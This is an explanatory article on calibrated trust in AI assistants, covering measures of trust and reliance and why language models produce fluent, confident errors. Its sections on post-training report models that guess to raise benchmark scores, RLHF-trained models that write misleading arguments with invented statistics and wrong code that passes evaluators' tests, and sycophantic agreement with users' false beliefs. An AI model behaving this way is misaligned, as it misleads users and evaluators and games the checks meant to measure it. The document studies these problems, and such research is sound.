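# Calibrated trust in AI systems: why people believe fluent errors, and what trust should rest on

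## What calibrated trust is and how it is measured

Calibrated trust is trust that matches how reliable a system is at a given task. People with calibrated trust rely on the system as much as that reliability justifies. Engineers and psychologists developed the idea with autopilots and factory controls in mind. Researchers now apply it to AI systems, particularly language models, the programs behind chat assistants.

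People mostly ask AI assistants about things they do not know, which makes wrong answers hard for them to notice. Someone who asks whether two medicines are safe to take together, for example, is unlikely to know enough to spot a mistake in the reply. They could check elsewhere, but that takes time, and a user who checked everything would hardly need the assistant. So users have to decide, for each answer, whether to accept it or check it, and they often never learn whether they decided well.

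### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

In ordinary speech, "trust" can mean a feeling, an action or a compliment to the thing trusted. Researchers need a separate word for each.

*Trust* is a willingness to rely on something while exposed to its errors. Most later work borrows its definition from *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on how people work with machines. Lee and See define trust as the expectation that an agent, human or automatic, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Some philosophers require more than this and doubt that a machine can be trusted in the full sense.

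*Reliance* is acting on a system's output or adopting it. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) stress that reliance is a behaviour, not a feeling, so an observer can see it directly. They also point out that either trust or reliance can occur without the other. A bank customer may distrust an adviser but still conclude that following the advice is the best option, or trust the adviser in general but decide that a particular piece of advice is wrong.

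Lee and See write that trust "guides, but does not completely determine, reliance", and they explain why with a sequence from social psychology. People form beliefs from information about a system, the beliefs shape an attitude, the attitude leads to an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if nothing gets in the way. An operator who trusts an automatic controller may have no time to switch it on, or may find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. Reliance also depends on people's workload and their confidence in their own ability.

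*Trustworthiness* is whatever in a system, person or institution makes trust in it deserved. *Overtrust* is more trust than a system's reliability on the task supports, and *undertrust* is less. The corresponding behaviours are *over-reliance*, seen when people adopt wrong output, and *under-reliance*, seen when they reject correct output.

### From misuse and disuse to calibration

Parasuraman and Riley (1997) described these two opposite failures in how people use automation before chat assistants existed. *Misuse* is over-reliance, which leads operators to stop monitoring the machine or to let its output bias their decisions. *Disuse* is neglect of automation that would have helped, and it is commonly caused by false alarms. They attribute many false alarms to designers who set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the danger is. Suppose a fault is present in one check out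 of 1,000, and a detector catches 99% of faults but also goes off in 1% of healthy cases. It will produce about ten false alarms for every true one. A crew that learns to ignore it is responding sensibly to experience, but loses the benefit of a good detector. Parasuraman and Riley add a third term, *abuse*, for when designers and managers automate a task without considering the effects on the people who work with the machine. Abuse can promote both misuse and disuse.

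Lee and See give cases of each. The pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted the autopilot and did not take manual control even as it flew the aircraft into a crash. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when the automatic navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills made the opposite error, rejecting automatic controllers and losing much of their benefit.

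Trust is calibrated when it corresponds exactly to what the system can objectively do, according to an account that *The more you know* (Kraus et al., 2019), a study of automated driving, traces to work by Muir in 1987. The sign of calibrated trust is that neither misuse nor disuse occurs. If both too much and too little trust do damage, the aim cannot be to raise trust, yet much of the commercial and academic interest in "building trust in AI" still treats every increase as a gain.

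Lee and See distinguish three ways in which trust can match capability. *Calibration*, in their narrower use of the word, is the match between the level of trust and the level of capability. *Resolution* is how finely trust separates different levels of capability. Suppose an assistant gets 99% of questions about capital cities right and 55% of questions about court decisions. A user who estimates 80% and 75% has poor resolution, because they have noticed the difference but greatly underestimate it. *Specificity* concerns what the trust attaches to. With high functional specificity, a person trusts one function of a system and not another, such as its arithmetic but not its references. With high temporal specificity, a person's trust follows changes in capability from moment to moment instead of staying fixed at a single long-run impression.

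With a controller in a paper mill, it may be enough to know which mode works well under which conditions. But a language model can answer one question correctly and the next one incorrectly, on the same subject and in the same tone, so trust in it has to be specific to each answer. Most of the discussion of measurement below is based on this requirement.

Lee and See reduce a long list of proposed bases for trust to *performance* (what the system does and has done), *process* (how it works) and *purpose* (why its designers built it, and whether it is being put to that use). People infer one from another, for example by taking good results as a sign of a sound mechanism or by using a known purpose to predict results. Trust tends to be fragile when it rests on only one of these bases and fairly stable when it rests on several. An operator who knows only that the machine has worked so far has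 little reason to keep trusting it when it fails.

### Warranted trust

Trust can also match reliability by accident. Suppose a user estimates an assistant's accuracy at 80% because its website looks expensive, and that happens to be correct. The user would have made the same estimate if the assistant had been right half the time.

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) excludes such cases by defining *warranted* trust by its cause. A person's trust in a model is warranted if the model's trustworthiness causes it, so that a change in the model's real ability would change the trust. The paper's example of unwarranted trust is trust based on a polished interface. Good interfaces and good models often go together because both cost money, but the interface does not make the predictions any better. If a user trusts a model because of its interface,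 damaging the model would not change that trust. Unwarranted trust may never lead to disappointment, since people can also trust a trustworthy model for bad reasons.

Jacovi and colleagues set two further conditions for trust. First, an error must be able to have bad consequences, and the person must recognize this. Second, the trust must be in a *contract*, their term for any expectation, spoken or unspoken, about what the model will do. The contract may be that the answers are correct, that the model does not discriminate by race, or that it keeps data private, and a model may be trustworthy on one of these but not another.

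Jacovi and colleagues conclude that trust in correctness, the most familiar contract, depends less on a model's general performance than on whether the user has access to the patterns that separate its right answers from its wrong ones. Suppose a model sorts cases into two classes and is right 50% of the time, no better than a coin toss. If it is right much more often about one part of the population than about another, and an explanation reveals this pattern to the user, then the user can trust the model on particular cases even though its overall accuracy is still 50%.

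Jacovi and colleagues describe two sources of warranted trust. *Intrinsic* trust comes from the reasoning. A doctor earns it by citing respectable studies for a diagnosis. With an AI model, the user must understand how the model actually reached its output, and that reasoning must fit what the user already considers good reasoning for the task. Both conditions are demanding. A small decision tree is easy to read, but a layperson who doesn't know how an expert should reason about the problem gains no intrinsic trust from reading it. *Extrinsic* trust comes from behaviour. A doctor earns it through a long history of correct diagnoses, or through a degree from a school known for rigorous examinations. For an AI model, it amounts to trust in the evaluation, which is warranted only if the cases tested resemble the ones the user will bring. Jacovi and colleagues list three forms of such evidence: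 expert opinion, the model's record after release, and test sets with known answers. Test sets are the easiest to control but usually resemble real use the least.

People who ask about a subject they do not know often lack the prior sense of good reasoning that intrinsic trust needs. They can still notice a contradiction or a lack of citations, but otherwise they depend on extrinsic sources, meaning evidence that someone else has gathered.

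*Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* (Liao and Sundar, 2022) argues that users judge a system's trustworthiness through cues in its interface, its documentation and the wording of its answers. Users with little time or expertise tend to process these cues by rule of thumb. In a survey of 2,500 people that Liao and Sundar describe, the cue people mentioned most often in judging a website was its "design look". Makers can fake cues, and even honest makers can choose misleading ones. Trust based on a cue is therefore only as reliable as the link between the cue and the system's real quality.

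The causal definition also yields a test. An experimenter measures how much people trust a model, secretly makes the model worse (or better, or replaces it with an oracle), lets people use it again, and then remeasures their trust. The size of the change shows how much of the trust was warranted.

### Measures of confidence

Some measures of calibration use a person's confidence in each answer, rated from 0 to 1. The simplest is the difference between the person's average confidence and the system's accuracy. If a user's confidence averages 0.95 and 80% of the answers are right, the user overestimates the system's accuracy by 0.15.

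Experiments with language models have added a comparison with the model's own confidence, meaning the probability that the model assigns to its answer. The *calibration gap*, which Steyvers and colleagues measured in experiments on how people read such answers, is the difference between the two:

calibration gap = people's average confidence in the answers − the model's average confidence in them

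A positive gap means that people are more confident in the answers than the model's internal figures would justify. The gap measures overtrust only to the extent that those figures are accurate. Suppose readers' confidence averages 0.80 and the model's averages 0.60. If the model is right 60% of the time, readers overtrust it by 0.20. If it is right 80% of the time, the gap is still 0.20, but the model's figures are too low and the readers' average confidence matches its accuracy.

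Neither figure has anything to do with telling one answer from another. For that there is *discrimination*, the chance that a correct answer gets more confidence than a wrong one:

discrimination = P(confidence in a random correct answer > confidence in a random wrong answer), with a tie counting as one half

Suppose a reader gives three correct answers 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two wrong answers 0.7 and 0.5. The correct answer has the higher number in five of the six possible pairs of one correct and one wrong answer (the exception is 0.6 against 0.7), so discrimination is 5/6, or about 0.83. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means separation no better than chance. Statisticians call this quantity the area under the ROC curve. It is the closest numerical measure to Lee and See's resolution and specificity, applied to single answers. It does not depend on the overall level of the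 numbers, so a reader who halves every number keeps the same discrimination.

### Measures of reliance

The other family of measures ignores what people feel and counts what they do:

over-reliance = pieces of wrong advice adopted / all pieces of wrong advice

under-reliance = pieces of correct advice rejected / all pieces of correct advice

The two need to be kept apart because a single overall figure can improve without people getting better at judging advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested AI advice that draws on several kinds of input. Adding plain-language explanations raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the advice was wrong, participants successfully overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The explanations made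 people somewhat more inclined to follow advice, and this effect did not differ measurably between correct and incorrect advice. When an adviser is mostly right, following it more often raises the overall score.

Researchers have not agreed on how to calculate appropriate reliance. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that set out to measure it. Sixteen reported the accuracy of the final decision, which cannot show whether the advice contributed to a correct decision. Thirteen reported over-reliance and only eight under-reliance. Papers may also use the same term for different measures, so two that both report 30% over-reliance may have measured different things. For example, one formula for over-reliance that Raees and Papangelis list counts only the cases where a person gave up the right answer for the system's wrong one, and divides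 by all cases of initial disagreement.

That narrower formula responds to a real problem, which Schemmer and colleagues set out. When a person ends up with the same wrong answer as the system, the system may have misled them, or they may have held that answer all along. The simple share counts both as over-reliance. The remedy is a two-step procedure: participants first answer alone, then see the advice, then answer again. Schemmer and colleagues look only at cases where the first answer and the advice differ and one of them is right. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, give the two resulting ratios in this form:

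relative AI reliance = switches to correct advice / (switches to correct advice + refusals of correct advice)

relative self-reliance = refusals of wrong advice / (refusals of wrong advice + switches to wrong advice)

Suppose two people each receive 20 pieces of wrong advice on yes-or-no questions, and each ends up with the wrong answer on 16. Measured as the simple share of wrong final answers, over-reliance is 80% for both. But the first person had answered 15 of the 20 wrongly before seeing the advice and kept four of the five correct answers, so their relative self-reliance is 4/5. The second had answered all 20 correctly and kept only four of those answers, so theirs is 4/20. The same over-reliance score therefore describes one person who needs to know more about the subject and another who needs to stop giving up correct answers.

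The two-step procedure has its own drawbacks. It drops every case in which the person and the system agree on a wrong answer, and *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites evidence that people scrutinize an AI's reasoning less when they agree with its conclusion. It also requires people to form an opinion first. Someone who turns to an assistant because they have no idea has no first answer to compare, so the simple share may be the better measure for them.

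It can be reasonable to adopt advice that turns out to be wrong. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish systematic errors, which follow a pattern that a person could learn, from random ones, which do not. If all the errors are random, the best policy is to always follow the system if it is better on average than the person, and never follow it if it is worse. They mention an example from earlier work in which the automation is right 99% of the time and the human 50%. A person who always defers to it adopts every piece of wrong advice, which is an over-reliance of 100%, but could hardly do better. The share of wrong advice a person adopts should therefore be judged against how many of those errors they could have caught and what they would have had to give up to do so.

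Most of these measures also assume that advice comes in separate pieces that a person either accepts or rejects. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) argue that conversation with a language model doesn't fit this assumption. An answer may be partly right. A user may adopt the outline of an argument but reject its facts, or may shift position over ten exchanges without any single moment of acceptance. Some questions, such as requests for career advice, may have no correct answer to score against. Among other things, they propose planting known errors in a model's answers, plotting how often people rely on answers against how often the answers are correct, and tracking whether users open the sources. They also suggest judging reliance by its outcome, so that relying on the model and missing one's goal counts as over-reliance.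 This last measure is less precise because it would also count a person who relied sensibly on an excellent system and had bad luck.

### Why questionnaires and behaviour diverge

Asking people how much they trust a system is much quicker than measuring how they rely on it, but their answers only loosely match their behaviour. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared participants' scores on a scale of trust and willingness to rely with how often they followed an AI's recommendation. The correlation was 0.425, which means that the scores accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. They accounted for about 7% of the variation in how much participants used the AI's explanations to reach a decision. Participants who used the underlying evidence more tended to score lower on the scale. Some of the unexplained variation must be noise, since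 a short scale and a limited number of decisions both give imprecise measurements, but the noise would have to be very large for the scale to be a good substitute for measuring behaviour.

Reported trust and reliance can differ for several reasons. The questionnaire measures people's attitude to the system as a whole, but they decide whether to rely on it case by case, and someone with a settled opinion of a system can still treat two of its answers very differently. Deadlines and effort also affect behaviour without changing the attitude. Jacovi and colleagues add that a question about trust measures nothing if the person has no stake in the answer. They examined seven datasets from a benchmark of language tasks, checking whether each task took people real effort and whether an error would harm anyone. Only two or three met both conditions. In the others, people could do the task themselves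 or would lose nothing from a mistake, so asking whether they "trust" the model would measure something else.

People also predict their own behavior poorly. In one experiment, every pilot who received a false automatic alert to shut down an engine did so, although the same pilots insisted in interviews that they would only have reduced its power to idle.

A high score on a trust questionnaire does not necessarily mean that someone will monitor automation carelessly. Lee and See report an experiment in which people took a test of "complacency", the general tendency to trust automation, and then monitored an automatic system of constant reliability. High scorers detected 53.4% of its failures, compared with 18.7% for low scorers. Lee and See suggest that people inclined to trust may be better at adjusting their trust to circumstances, but they say this guess needs testing.

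Questionnaires are still useful for studying whether people will start using a system, because they record people's attitude toward it. But they cannot show whether people accept the system's right answers and reject its wrong ones.

### A worked example

The measures can disagree, and a small calculation shows which one matters for the user. Suppose an assistant gives 100 answers, of which 80 are right. Each error the user misses causes a loss of 100, in money or any other unit. Checking an answer takes 10 of the same unit and always reveals whether the answer is right, and an error caught in time causes no further loss.

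If the user's confidence in an answer is *c*, accepting it unchecked carries an expected loss of (1 − *c*) × 100. Checking carries a fixed loss of 10, so the user should check when (1 − *c*) × 100 is greater than 10, or when *c* is below 0.90. In general, the threshold is 1 − (loss from a check ÷ loss from an error).

Three users follow this rule faithfully and differ only in the confidence they bring to it.

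| User | Confidence | Average | Discrimination | Answers checked | Errors missed | Cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 for every answer | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| B | 0.80 for every answer | 0.80 | 0.5 | 100 | 0 | 10 |
| C | 0.95 for right answers, 0.20 for wrong ones | 0.80 | 1 | 20 | 0 | 2 |

User A overtrusts the assistant, checks nothing and accepts all 20 errors. User B's confidence of 0.80 matches the assistant's accuracy. Because 0.80 is below the threshold, B checks every answer, and B's loss is half of A's. User C has the same average confidence as B but a fifth of B's loss, because C is less confident in the answers that are more likely to be wrong. To reduce the loss this far, a user has to know which answers to doubt as well as how often the assistant is right.

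By the usual statistical standard, B is better calibrated than C, even though C does much better. Exactly 80% of the answers to which B gives 0.80 are right, so B's forecasts are perfectly calibrated. C's are a little off, because all the answers to which C gives 0.95 are right and none of those to which C gives 0.20 are. Measures of over-reliance and under-reliance don't show C's advantage either. Both users end up adopting every correct answer and no wrong one, so both score zero on each measure, and neither measure counts B's 80 needless checks.

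Merely varying one's confidence does not help either. If C's numbers were shuffled so that the 0.20s fell on 20 answers at random, the average would still be 0.80, but the 20 checks would catch only about four errors. The other 16 would go through, and the cost would rise to 18 per answer, nearly as high as A's and well above that of B, who makes no distinctions between answers.

Nobody can tell right answers from wrong ones perfectly, as C does. A more plausible user assigns a confidence of 0.95 to 70 of the right answers and 5 of the wrong ones, and 0.35 to the remaining 25. Average confidence is again 0.80, and discrimination is about 0.81. This user checks 25 answers and catches 15 of the 20 errors. The average loss is 7.5 per answer, of which 5 comes from the five errors the user trusted. That is better than B's result, though by less than one might expect when three-quarters of the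 errors are caught.

The effect of overtrust also depends on how much an uncaught error costs. If an error costs only 20, the threshold falls to 0.50. A and B then both accept everything and lose 4 per answer, so A's inflated opinion does no harm. If an error costs 1,000, the threshold is 0.99 and everyone, including C, checks everything. When a check costs 10, A's overtrust leads to a worse decision than B's only if an error costs between 50 and 200, because the threshold then lies between the assistant's actual accuracy and A's estimate of it.

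## Why AI systems produce fluent and confident errors

Users who want to check only the doubtful answers need a way to identify them, and the most obvious sign is the writing. A person who writes precisely about drug interactions has probably studied them, but a language model can write just as precisely about an interaction that does not exist.

Developers build a chat assistant in two stages. In *pretraining*, they train a *base model* to predict text from an enormous collection of documents. In *post-training*, they adjust the base model to answer questions and behave as they want. Both stages contribute to *hallucination*, which is plausible but false output.

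### Common style, rare facts

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, as a day and month, and only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three answers had the right format but were wrong, since his birthday is in autumn. Training text contains many birthdays, so a model has ample evidence of how people write them. But it may have only one example of a particular person's birthday, or none, and other people's birthdays don't help because no pattern connects names to dates. Similarly, a model can easily learn the layout of a legal citation from other citations, but it can't easily learn the page number that way.

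Kalai and colleagues turn this into a theorem by comparing the writing of statements with a task that looks easier, judging whether a given statement is valid. Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible errors. A test consists half of valid statements from the training text and half of errors picked at random from E. The model serves as the judge: it accepts any statement to which it gives a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors, and rejects the rest. Then

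the model's error rate when writing ≥ 2 × its error rate when judging − |V|/|E| − δ

The judge can fail by accepting errors or by rejecting valid statements. Each error it accepts has a probability above 1/|E|, so the share of errors it accepts cannot exceed the share of the model's output that those errors make up. If it rejects valid statements, the model has given them less probability than the training text does, and the missing probability must be elsewhere. A little of it (at most |V|/|E|) can be on other low-probability valid statements, and some may reflect a general mismatch, δ, between the model's probabilities and those of the training text. The rest is on errors. Pretraining keeps δ small, because a model with a large δ could improve its predictions just by rescaling its probabilities.

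For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, the result implies that if 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, a base model should hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthday questions. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who estimated the chance that the next observation will be new from the share of past observations that occurred only once, so many facts with a single mention imply many more with none. The exact bound subtracts corrections of about one percentage point, plus δ, for a billion training examples and 364 wrong dates per person.

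The theorem assumes error-free training text, so the many mistakes in real text should make models err more often. Some errors also have other causes. DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" in all ten trials, partly because language models process text in chunks of several letters. A reasoning model from the same company, which spells the word out before answering, counted them correctly.

Even so, hallucination is not inevitable. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program would never hallucinate if it answered only from a database and a calculator and said "I don't know" to everything else. Pretraining explains why a model lacks some facts and produces false ones in their place, but not why a finished assistant still guesses a date when it could admit that it doesn't know.

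### Tests that reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues attribute confident errors partly to the way developers test their models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but can't lower it.

Suppose two models take a 100-question test. Both can answer 60 of the questions. On the other 40, model A says "I don't know", and model B guesses and is right a quarter of the time.

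| Model | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Score, no penalty | Score, 1 point off per error | Score, 3 points off per error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| B | 70 | 30 | 0 | 70 | 40 | −20 |

Under the usual scoring, B scores ten points higher than A, although B has given its users 30 false answers and A has given none. Nine of the ten influential benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues looked at used strictly right-or-wrong scoring. The tenth, WildBench, can give partial credit for "I don't know", but may still score that lower than a fair answer containing a hallucination.

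The paper proposes that existing tests state a confidence target *t* in their instructions and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each error. A correct answer earns 1 point, and "I don't know" earns 0. If a model's chance of being right is *c*, answering earns *c* − (1 − *c*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) points on average, which is above zero only when *c* is greater than *t*. A target of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1, and 0.75 gives a penalty of 3 (the paper misprints it as 2). Some school examinations, including earlier versions of the American SAT, have long deducted points for wrong answers.

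The argument establishes the direction of the incentive but not how much it contributes to hallucination in any particular model. A recent release illustrates the choice developers face. Anthropic reports that, when asked factual questions without access to sources, its model Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 and gives both more correct and more incorrect answers. Its net accuracy score is slightly lower, although it would have scored higher than Mythos 5 on a test that counted only correct answers.

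### Training on what people prefer

Post-training commonly includes *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People pick the better of two answers, many times over. A second program, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and developers train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If raters cannot tell a correct answer from a convincing wrong one, the training will favour both.

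In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested for this effect in people. They trained one small model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. They had 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students judge outputs from before and after the training, without telling them which was which. Readers had three minutes per answer and programmers had ten, and both earned more money for correct judgements.

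After RLHF, the rate at which evaluators approved outputs rose by 6.0 and 9.4 percentage points in two versions of the reading task and by 14.3 in programming, while correctness barely changed. The share of wrong outputs they accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% in one version of the reading task, from 46.7% to 70.2% in the other, and from 29.6% to 47.9% in programming. Before training, the argument for a wrong answer was often muddled, and might begin in favor of one option and end in favor of the other. After training, the arguments were consistent, and some included invented statistics. Wrong programs became harder to read but passed the few simple tests that the evaluators wrote.

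The experiment behind these figures had serious faults, though people often cite them as proof that RLHF makes models deceptive. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll on the site ICLR Blogposts, examines the experiment's code. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), but the model in training received only about the first 482. Chandna and colleagues estimate that 86–88% of the examples therefore lacked enough information to determine the answer. The reward model was never given the story. Under those conditions, training could improve the model's arguments for its answers but could hardly improve the answers themselves.

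Chandna and colleagues restored the missing text, switched to a newer model and added prompts for step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original set-up. They reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the study with human evaluators. Wen and colleagues' figures therefore still show what the original evaluators accepted from a model that had little chance of being right, but they are weak evidence of how much ordinary RLHF misleads people. Chandna and colleagues do accept that optimizing for human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

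There is better evidence for a narrower effect, *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when this makes its answers less accurate. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains how a small preference among raters can grow into a large change in behaviour. In this analysis, training multiplies the probability of each response by e^(β × reward), then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. The number β measures how strongly training favours high-reward responses.

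In the simplest case, every response that endorses a user's false belief earns 0.5 more reward than every response that corrects it. Training then multiplies the odds of endorsement by e^(0.5β). A base model that endorses the belief 30% of the time would do so 41% of the time after training at β = 1 and 76% of the time at β = 4. One that endorses it only 1% of the time would reach about 7% at β = 4. Training therefore raises the endorsement rate most when the base model gives substantial probability to both responses, and much less when it already corrects the belief almost every time.

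In this account, raters' preference for being agreed with biases the reward, and optimization amplifies that bias. In computational experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that the bias was common and shifted behaviour in every configuration they considered. They propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward, just large enough to stop sycophancy from rising above the base model's level.

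### Warmth and accuracy

Many companies want their assistants to sound friendly. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested whether training models to sound this way makes them less reliable. They took 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the replies in a warmer tone, with instructions to keep the content the same. They then trained five models on the rewritten conversations.

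The warm models made more errors than the originals on questions of general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The paper's abstract gives increases of 10 to 30 percentage points, but the average increase on plain questions was 7.43 points. The increase was larger in conversations where tact conflicts with accuracy, at 11 points when the user stated a false belief and 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness.

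Further training can damage a model regardless of tone, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on "cold" versions of the same replies. Those models stayed about as accurate as the originals or improved, so warmth seemed to be the cause of the warm models' lower accuracy.

*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (Shi, Mehreen and colleagues, 2026) disputes this with a different control. The researchers trained three models on about ten times as many conversations from the same source, with either the original replies or warm ones. Training on the original replies did about as much harm as training on the warm ones. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, Llama 3.1 8B fell from 74% to 65% with either kind. The two papers share three tests of factual accuracy, which gives nine comparisons across the three models. The version trained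 on warm replies scored lower than the one trained on the original replies in four comparisons, higher in four and the same in one. Shi and colleagues attribute the decline to the mismatch between long, casual conversations and short factual questions.

The two controls test slightly different things. Cold rewriting makes replies short and direct, which may itself help on factual questions, so the gap between warm and cold models could overstate the damage from warmth. But a mismatch in training data cannot explain all of Shi and colleagues' results. When they instructed GPT-4o-mini to be warm in every reply, without any training, its trivia score dropped from 73.2% to 62.0%. The prompt with the best trivia score told the model to keep warmth for emotional content and answer factual questions directly. The instruction to be warm in every reply raised Llama's mathematics score from 39.0% to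 64.6%, so the effect varies considerably by model and task. Indiscriminate warmth can therefore reduce accuracy, but the 7.43 points probably include some damage from the training data.

### Stated confidence

A model that makes mistakes could still be safe to use if users knew how confident it was in each answer. The two ways to find out are to read the probability the model assigns to the answer internally and to ask the model to state its confidence as a number.

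Base models do rather well on the first measure, and post-training makes them worse. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared six open models before and after post-training, using multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects. They sorted the answers by confidence into ten groups and averaged the difference between confidence and accuracy across the groups. Post-training raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points on average but widened that difference by 13.1 points. The usual chat format widened it by another 2.7 points. In the larger Qwen3 model, for example, the difference rose from 4 to 14 points.

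The models were also more confident in answers that appeared to be their own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed each model the same answer either as its own reply or as part of the user's message, and asked how likely it was to be right. Average confidence was 16 to 27 points higher when the answer appeared as the model's reply, depending on how they asked. Following up with "are you sure?" is therefore less reliable than pasting the answer into a new message as one's own suggestion, which should give a less inflated estimate.

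Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, asked 11 commercial and open models from 2024 and 2025 how confident they were in their answers. The models' stated confidence averaged 88%, but only 79% of their answers were right. Overconfidence was greatest on hard questions. In one task, a model had to guess the age at which a person would die, given their sex and an age they had already reached, and state the probability that the guess was within a certain number of years. US government life tables supplied the true probability. The models' confidence rose as the margin widened, but by less than the true probability did. For a margin of one year, their average confidence was 34.2%, when the true figure was 9.6%. For a margin of 20 years, it was 80.5%, when the true figure was 92.0%.

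Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, did much better at this task. The correlation between their stated confidence and the true probability was 0.94, compared with 0.48 for the other models. Claude Haiku 3's stated confidence averaged 79.8%, but it scored 53.0%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's averaged 53.4% and it scored 53.8%. This is a large improvement, but on a single artificial task whose difficulty is visible in the question. The wording of an ordinary factual question may not reveal that the fact is rare.

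Even if a model can estimate well how likely it is to be right, that doesn't help the reader unless its answer reflects the estimate. Anthropic, assessing its 2026 model Opus 5, found "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure of. People don't usually ask a model for a percentage, so they see only the confident answer.

### How often models are wrong

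Published error rates count different things. OpenAI measured its 2025 models and their predecessors on ChatGPT traffic with web browsing switched on, and gave separate figures for single claims and for whole responses:

| Model | Claims that were wrong | Responses with at least one major wrong claim | Correct claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
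| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |

The share of responses with a major error fell by more than three-quarters from o3 to gpt-5-thinking, both reasoning models, with hardly any loss of content. It fell less from GPT-4o to gpt-5-main, and gpt-5-main also made fewer correct claims per response.

A model's error rate without browsing depends heavily on how one treats abstentions. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a digest of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports the model's results on deliberately hard questions in 12 languages, drawn from Wikipedia articles that existed in only one language. The model was wrong on 12.1% of the questions and replied "Unsure" to 55.2%. If it got the remaining third right, about 27% of the answers it gave were wrong, and this is the figure that should matter to a user who has just received an answer.

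A 2025 study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC found that 45% of AI assistants' answers about the news had at least one significant issue. This much-quoted figure includes problems such as missing or misleading sources, so it is not the share of answers that were wrong. About 20% of all answers had major accuracy problems.

Error rates have fallen between generations of models, but not with every release. Anthropic describes hallucination and sycophancy in Sonnet 5 as "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6. But *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Opus 5 is more prone to hallucination than the earlier Fable 5. Mythos 5.1 also gives more wrong answers than Mythos 5 on questions without sources.

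## Why readers take a fluent answer for a correct one

Error rates like these describe a model as a whole. A user who does not want to look up a single answer can judge it only by how easily it reads, how sure it sounds, how much explanation it includes and how friendly it is. These are all better signs of knowledge in a person than in a language model.

### Ease of reading

Psychologists use the term *processing fluency* for how easy information feels to take in, a feeling that affects whether people judge the information to be true. True statements often feel easy because people have met them before or because they fit with other things people know, so a reader with nothing else to go on may take ease as evidence of truth. In a 1999 experiment, Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read against a white background.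 People judged the hard-to-read statements true about as often as chance would predict, and the easy-to-read ones more often.

Nearly everything a chat assistant writes is easy to read, which can lead readers to accept plausible language as a substitute for truth. Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence* calls this error *epistemia*.

The evidence that ease of reading leads people to mistake an AI system's wrong answers for correct ones is still indirect. In the experiments on chat assistants described below, the wrong answers were as fluent as the right ones, and nobody compared the wrong answers with clumsy versions of themselves. Wen and colleagues' study of RLHF comes closest to such a comparison, but training there changed more about the arguments than how easy they were to follow. Fluency probably contributes to the error, but these studies do not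 show how much.

### Confident wording

The *confidence heuristic* is the assumption that a more confident adviser knows more and is right more often. Price and Stone (2004) tested it in three experiments, reported in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*. College students compared two fictional financial advisers, who each judged how likely various stocks were to rise. In all three experiments, the students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser to the reasonably well calibrated one. Wake Forest University reported in 2001 that two thirds of the participants would rather have hired the overconfident adviser.

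Suppose two advisers pick the same stocks, and 70% of their picks go up. One gives each pick a 70% chance of rising, and the other gives it 95%. They are right equally often, but the second adviser is overconfident by 25 percentage points. Price and Stone found that this kind of overconfidence made an adviser seem more knowledgeable. In their third experiment, it also made students think the adviser had been right about more of the stocks.

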